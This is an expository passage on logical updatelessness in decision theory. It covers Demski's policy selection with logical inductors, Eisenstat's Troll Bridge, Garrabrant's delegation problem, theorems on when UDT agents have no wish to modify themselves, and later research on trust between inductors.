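The weekly predictor never takes the digit as given, since it always considers what the agent would do if the digit were even. Under this rule, then, the agent should keep paying. The rule doesn't help with Lizard World either, because the lizards reward a policy for what it would do on Earth, regardless of how much evidence the agent has that it is on Earth. But the rule can stop a poor prior from spoiling the many decisions that don't affect payoffs in other possible worlds.

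That would be especially useful for mathematics, because a policy that is best according to a logical inductor's arbitrary first prices may be worthless. But the rule assumes that one can list the agent's possible observations, and thinking isn't divided into separate observations. Demski and colleagues propose to treat all of the agent's current prices together as its observation. A statement describing all those prices is far longer than any the inductor has priced so far, so the agent has no probability for its next observation unless the theory adds a rule that supplies one.

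## Choosing a policy before the digit is known

In the ninth case, the agent hasn't met a predictor yet. It can't compute the digit now but will be able to later, and it must decide now how its later self will act. This decision was simpler in the successor argument, where the AI was writing a program for one offer whose terms it knew and only had to choose whether the program would pay. An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming needs a general method.

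Scott Garrabrant points out in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) that an updateless agent can choose its whole policy at the start if it is uncertain only about ordinary observations. The usual models assume logical omniscience, so the agent reasons as well at the start as it ever will. It can write a table with one row for each sequence of observations it might make, and its later selves only have to look up the right row. If it will see ten coin tosses, the table has 1,024 rows.

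An agent that learns mathematics will have later selves that are cleverer than it is, so it can't write a policy table with a row for everything they might work out. Instead, it has to hand control to a complicated program whose reasoning it can't follow. Garrabrant classes this with the problem of building a powerful AI, since in both cases a limited party designs a stronger one and wants it to keep serving the first party's aims. To be reflectively consistent, the agent needs a single centre of control that is simple enough for the early self to use and that the later, much stronger self still obeys.

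### Two attempts at staying ignorant

One idea is to start with an agent that has been given no mathematics, such as one that uses a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that never sees a theorem. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why this doesn't leave the agent uncertain about the digits of pi. A universal inductor gives more probability to sequences that a short program can produce. A short program produces all the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a million digits and then departs from it takes a longer one. Once a sequence has started like pi, the inductor therefore predicts that it will continue like pi, even without the axioms of arithmetic. Its uncertainty is about which theory describes its world, not about how a calculation will come out.

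In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski instead judged strategies by their average results over a long series of similar problems. Suppose Nesov's predictor works through successive digits of pi. If about half are even, always paying averages $4,950 per digit and always refusing averages $0, so the agent pays even when it knows the current digit. The agent changes strategy only when another strategy's average is higher by more than a fixed margin, so it doesn't keep switching forever. Demski proved that if the averages settle and the effects of early mistakes fade, the agent eventually does nearly as well as the best strategy it considers.

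However, the answer depends on the series. If the series contains only the even digits, always paying loses $100 on average, so the agent refuses, although its situation when the predictor asks is the same. Demski compared choosing a series to choosing a prior, and thought a broader series would usually be safer. The method also assumes that the agent can work out what another strategy would have earned, which requires a theory of counterlogicals.

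### Policy selection

Later that year, Demski proposed a method that needs neither a series nor an agent that knows no mathematics. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses one logical inductor at two stages of its thinking:

1. Run the inductor to an early day, f(n), where f(n) keeps growing with n but much more slowly.
2. Take a finite list of programs, each of which reads the inductor's prices on the later day n and outputs an act.
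3. Use the prices on day f(n) to estimate the utility of using each program, and choose the program with the highest estimate. Occasionally choose another one, in a way the early prices can't predict, so that the estimates rest on experience.
4. Run the inductor to day n, give its prices to the chosen program, and do what the program outputs.

The early inductor doesn't need to predict the prices on day n, because the chosen program will read them. The list of programs has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one. But if it grows too fast, the top-rated program will usually be one that the inductor has overrated. If it grows slowly enough, a trader can profit by betting that the top-rated programs will do worse than estimated, and this corrects the estimates.

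Suppose the price of "even" for some digit is 0.50 on day f(n), and the digit is settled by day n. The early prices then serve as the old prior in the 2013 workshop's proposal. Under those prices, the best program for meeting Nesov's predictor pays whenever asked, so the agent pays even though it already knows that the digit is even. For a straight bet on the digit's parity, the best program looks the digit up.

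### A predictor weaker than the agent

A predictor can influence an agent that thinks for longer than the predictor does. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an open box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. Otherwise it leaves the closed box empty. The predictor runs the inductor for longer than f(n) but stops well before n, so the agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and find out what is in the closed box.

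An updateful agent does this and then takes both boxes, because the extra $1,000 is there whatever the closed box holds. Over many rounds even a weak predictor learns to expect that, so the agent finds the closed box empty and gets $1,000. An agent that uses policy selection chooses its program before the predictor has finished thinking, so the predictor has time to repeat that choice and respond to it. According to the early prices, the closed box will be full if the program takes only that box, so the agent chooses such a program and gets $1,000,000. It can do slightly better with a program that takes both boxes just under 5% of the time, which adds almost $50 on average.

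*Two Types of Updatelessness* (Demski, 2018) distinguishes this case from Nesov's. The agent that leaves the $1,000 behind ends up richer in its actual situation, while the agent that pays when the digit is even ends up poorer, and the benefit goes to a case it no longer believes in. How much that benefit counts depends on the prior, and it is unclear what prior to use for mathematics. Demski suggested that an agent might use a method with firm guarantees for problems like the boxes and a rougher one for problems like Nesov's.

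With policy selection, the agent can also use the price that Levine suggested putting on an opponent's cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The early inductor could choose a program that cooperates with a probability slightly above that price. Two such programs would push each other's prices up until both nearly always cooperated. The arrangement is not quite stable, because each could gain by cooperating slightly less often. Demski didn't know how the game would go between agents with different f.

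The choice of policy also depends on the information the inductor starts with. Suppose an agent's creator reads its code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting is a chore, but the agent would rather do it than never exist. If the agent chooses its program before working out that it exists, a flower-planting program looks best. But if the inductor receives camera images or axioms about the agent from the beginning, it can infer by day f(n) that the agent exists, and then planting looks like a chore with no benefit.

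### How early the choice should be

If f(n) is too large, the early inductor's prices already reflect the digit. Once its price for "odd" falls below 1/101, the agent expects to lose money by paying Nesov's predictor, so it chooses a program that refuses.

If f(n) is too small, the agent chooses using prices that are still arbitrary. The inductor might assign a price of 0.90 to the claim that anyone who pays a predictor goes to prison, and the later self would have to run a program chosen on that basis. A slow-growing f also delays when the agent starts choosing sensibly. Suppose the prices become reasonable on day 1,000,000. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses sensibly once n reaches 10^12. If f(n) is the number of digits in n, it has to wait until n has a million digits.

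No clear boundary separates too little thought from too much. In Demski's example, a predictor makes an offer that depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number is a random one near 10^100. If it is composite, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is prime, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 when asked. About one number in 230 of this size is prime, so an agent that knows nothing else expects to lose about $56 by agreeing to pay. If it notices that the number is odd, the chance of a prime doubles and the expected loss shrinks to about $12. If it also notices that 3 does not divide the number, it expects to gain about $32 by agreeing. A full test then shows that the number is composite, so agreeing is certain to lose $100. The best policy has changed twice, and the theory gives no rule for when the agent should have stopped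 thinking and chosen.

One reader suggested adding more layers, so that a very early inductor would choose how to use an early one, which would choose how to use the late one. Soto replied that he and Demski had tried something similar. Extra layers give more protection against learning the wrong thing too soon, but they also give more control to the inductor's earliest and least sensible stage. Soto thought no general solution could exist, because an agent would already have to know which facts to ignore, either by thinking about them or by starting with a lucky prior. Designers could still look for an f that works well for the problems people expect to face.

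Another reader doubted that an agent could tell which digits are hard. Suppose the agent can check only short proofs, the predictor can check medium ones, and settling the digit takes a long one. The agent can't prove that the predictor is unable to settle the digit, so it can't rule out that the predictor may refute "the digit is even". From that refuted premise, the predictor could prove that any agent would pay if the digit were even, and so reward every agent. Demski answered that a logical inductor doesn't need a proof, since it can learn from experience that digits of this sort are hard. That seems right, but the inductor needs time to gain that experience, which is another reason not to make f(n) too small.

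Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it comes with no principle for choosing f. It also chooses the agent's program only once. If the chosen program ranks another equally fast program above itself, it can often use the day-n prices to predict that program's actions and copy them. Demski expected a consistency result along these lines to be provable, but the agent would still never reconsider its first choice in light of what it later learned.

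### Troll Bridge

No choice of f lets policy selection solve a problem devised by Sam Eisenstat. He originally meant it as an objection to judging counterlogicals by the length of proofs. *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents it as a story. An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic, and the agent then gets −10.

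In the simplest version, the agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic of what each act would earn, and takes the act with the best proven result. The troll blows up the bridge if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, because then the agent could prove anything. The agent proves that if it crossed, the bridge would blow up, though one would expect it to be unsure.

The proof applies Löb's theorem to the statement S, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". By the theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then it proves S.

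1. Suppose S is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing earns 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic therefore proves both that crossing earns −10 and that it earns some other amount. Since the agent does cross, arithmetic contradicts itself.
4. The troll blows up the bridge when arithmetic contradicts itself, so the agent gets −10.
5. This shows, within Peano arithmetic, that if S is provable then S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

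The agent finds this proof and doesn't cross. This is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove its own logic consistent. But an agent that weighs probabilities also refuses. Such an agent often has a rule that makes it take any act it is certain it won't take, which keeps it from ever being certain about its own choices. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of that rule, much the same proof works. The agent is then certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, however unlikely the rule is to apply. It would refuse even if it gained 10 points by crossing safely and lost only a millionth of a point in an explosion.

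Learning doesn't help either. Suppose the agent uses a logical inductor, meets the bridge every day and occasionally crosses at random, and the troll blows up the bridge only on those random crossings. The agent may cross safely for years, collecting 10 points each time, and then find the proof and stop. An agent that learns only from rewards and never reasons about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

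With policy selection, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent is trying out a random program. If the early inductor has a proof that crossing is disastrous, its prices can't favour crossing, so the agent could cross only at random, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that crossing is disastrous. A slow-growing f delays the day on which the early inductor finds the proof but can't prevent it, because f has to keep growing. Demski had only a sketch of this argument. One reader doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth insisted on crossing. Demski expected the trader to go broke once the theorems started to contradict it, but agreed that the argument needed careful checking.

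Another reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. On this reader's account, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it has proved its own consistency. It is therefore inconsistent and had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player judging a move has to work out what it leads to without first assuming that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise the player may avoid a good move merely because playing it would look mad. This is a persuasive criticism of the agent's reasoning, although it doesn't supply a better method. The puzzle matters to the theory because an agent that chooses its policy in advance relies on its estimates of what each policy would lead to, and here more thought makes those estimates worse.

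### Agents that have no wish to rewrite themselves

An agent that has chosen a policy for its later self also needs its later self to follow that policy. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* presents the informal argument that updateless agents will do so, then criticizes it. The argument is that an agent that already honours every commitment it would have wanted to make doesn't need to make commitments or modify itself.

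Earlier attempts to prove that an agent would trust its later self, which dealt with agents that act only on proofs, also ran into Löb's theorem. If an agent and its successor used the same logic, and the agent could prove of every act that "if my successor proves this act safe, it is safe", then the agent could prove every act safe. Stuart Armstrong noticed that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle. Demski and colleagues built on this in *Understanding Trust* and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

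They study two versions of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, or UDT. Both use the prior to calculate the expected utility E(u):

- UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy π that maximizes E(u | my policy is π).
- UDT 1.0, on observing o, chooses the act a that maximizes E(u | my response to o is a).

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets doing so, and then presses again, knowing this is the second press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its prior probability that the first press was green is below one third, red looks better on the second press, and the agent may end up with $5. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green twice.

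Theorem 1 shows that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. It assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. For example, a robot could solder its own circuits so that it will pay a predictor tomorrow, or it could pretend to solder them and pay tomorrow anyway. Both policies have the same expected utility. The theorem makes precise the guarantee that gave updateless agents their advantage in the debate over Nesov's problem.

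Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because one huge calculation chooses everything, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. No powerful agent could work that way. Demski and colleagues want theorems that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. How an agent can do this is Garrabrant's delegation problem.

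Theorem 2 concerns UDT 1.0, which makes one decision at a time. It keeps the fairness assumption and adds a second, that the agent has no coordination problems. This means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in that policy must also look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The agent with the buttons violates this, since pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green looks worse when considered alone. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. But this result follows almost entirely from the second assumption, which comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

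Theorem 3 replaces that assumption with five narrower ones, so the agent comes to trust itself by reasoning about how it decides. Suppose the robot can solder its circuits on Monday to determine what it will do on Tuesday.

- *Limited Self-Modification*: the soldering changes exactly one response, and the new response is not another self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: soldering is worth as much as pretending to solder, given that the robot would make the new response on Tuesday anyway.
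- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the robot expects at least as much from "whichever Tuesday response belongs to the best pair of acts" as from the best particular pair it can name.
- *Action Coordination*: the robot is certain that the Tuesday response that looks best alone is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 on Tuesday, though it may not know what UDT 1.0 will recommend.

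The first two assumptions imply that soldering is worth no more than the best pair of a Monday act without soldering and a Tuesday response. The third implies that the robot loses nothing if it stops naming the Tuesday response and relies on whichever one belongs to the best pair. The fourth implies that this response will look best when considered alone, and the fifth that the robot will choose it anyway. The best Monday act without soldering is therefore worth at least as much as soldering. The robot trusts its Tuesday self without knowing what that self will do, as the Vingean principle requires.

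Theorem 4, an earlier variant in an appendix, reaches the same conclusion with different versions of the third and fourth assumptions. It assumes that the robot expects that choosing the best act will achieve the best value, and that the robot is certain that learning one of its responses would never change which other response is best. Demski and colleagues prefer Theorem 3.

Demski and colleagues let the agent change only one response, whereas real self-modification can change far more. They expect to relax that limit but not to remove it, since an agent that learns can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time. The robot must also assign probabilities to its own expectations, and the known framework for doing this without contradiction is impossible to compute. Faith in Joint Argmax is especially demanding, and they compare it to knowing how good your next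 chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

The theorems also don't rule out all self-modification. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer self-modification may still be indifferent to it, and an indifferent agent could modify itself.

### From observations to whole states of mind

None of these theorems covers an agent that will later compute a digit of pi. They assume a fixed prior and a definite list of possible observations, and their demanding assumptions about self-knowledge partly require the agent to foresee the results of its own calculations. Eisenstat had earlier found a limited result for agents that do use logical induction. It showed roughly that such an agent eventually trusts its own choices over those of any efficient program for a fixed number of steps, but it did not cover updateless agents. Improving on this result was one of the clearest open problems in the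 field, according to *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024).

Demski and colleagues propose treating the inductor's entire list of prices as the observation, so that a policy specifies an act for each list the agent might see. The agent then needs a probability for each list it might see tomorrow, which the inductor alone doesn't provide. Eisenstat's *Bayesian Logical Induction*, which *Understanding Trust* describes in an appendix, supplies these probabilities.

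It calls the statements that traders deal in on a given day "small" and all others "large". The logical induction criterion leaves the prices of large statements open, so Eisenstat is free to set them by extra rules. Small statements keep their prices, after some rounding that leaves only finitely many possible lists for each day. If the agent supposes that the list on some later day will be L, it adopts L's prices, and if it supposes several lists for different days, it adopts those of the latest. Finally, today's price for a statement A must equal

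- the sum, over all possible lists L for tomorrow, of P(tomorrow's list is L) × (L's price for A).

Suppose "even" is priced at 0.50 today and only two price lists are possible tomorrow, one with "even" at 0.90 and the other at 0.40. The first list must then have probability 0.20, since 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.50. Tomorrow's price change is an ordinary update on observing which list appeared. An updateless agent can therefore weigh in advance what to do under each list, as it would for heads and tails.

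The rules still allow absurd answers. An agent that is certain tomorrow's prices will equal today's satisfies them. It would give probability zero to every change in price, and its prices for small statements would probably conflict with this certainty, since a logical inductor learns that its prices move. Demski and colleagues conclude that large statements need more rules than Eisenstat's.

An updateless agent also has to estimate what would follow if it paid in response to a given list, and the statement that it does so is again a large one. *Logically updateless decision-making* (Soto and Demski, 2023) gives extra conditions under which one can define a version of UDT for logical inductors. As Demski and colleagues later acknowledged, that version was not very good, and it led to no theorem about self-modification. They now conjecture that two further conditions would help. The first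 is that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even for large statements. The second, which Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes something of all numbers believes it at least as strongly of each particular number, however long the statement about that number is. This condition would let the agent apply what it has learned about paying in general to paying in response to one enormous list of prices. Demski and colleagues hope that some version of these conditions will allow a theorem for UDT 1.0.

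### Demski's later work

According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, January 2026), the 2025 follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* treats every act as having some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. It no longer treats self-modification as a special kind of act that always works. Demski considers this change an incremental improvement. It brings the model closer to real machines, in which a careless act can accidentally damage a program.

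Early in 2026 Demski also described a disadvantage of UDT compared with updateful theories, which need only the agent's current probabilities and the acts open to it. UDT also needs a prior, and someone has to decide which mathematical truths that prior already contains. One possible remedy is a form of open-minded updatelessness in which the agent keeps its prior alongside its current probabilities. Demski also sketched a view on which an agent may reasonably refuse to pay a predictor if it cares only about the actual world and treats the result of the coin toss as part of finding out what it cares about. On that view, the steel agent's uncertainty about its goal and Nesov's uncertainty about a digit would be much the same.

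Demski's next project, with Anson Berns, is about when one logical inductor should trust another. The trusting inductor stands for human progress in science and philosophy and the trusted one for the progress of AI, so an answer would bear on when people can justifiably rely on a system that out-thinks them. *What Comes with Cheap Math* (Demski, 2026) describes how they developed the results over two months, largely by talking with Claude and having it check the proofs in Lean. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but Demski warns that people still have to judge whether those assumptions describe the world, and that this is now the slow part of the work. The agents in the model are updateful and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Demski lists updatelessness among the things the model leaves out.
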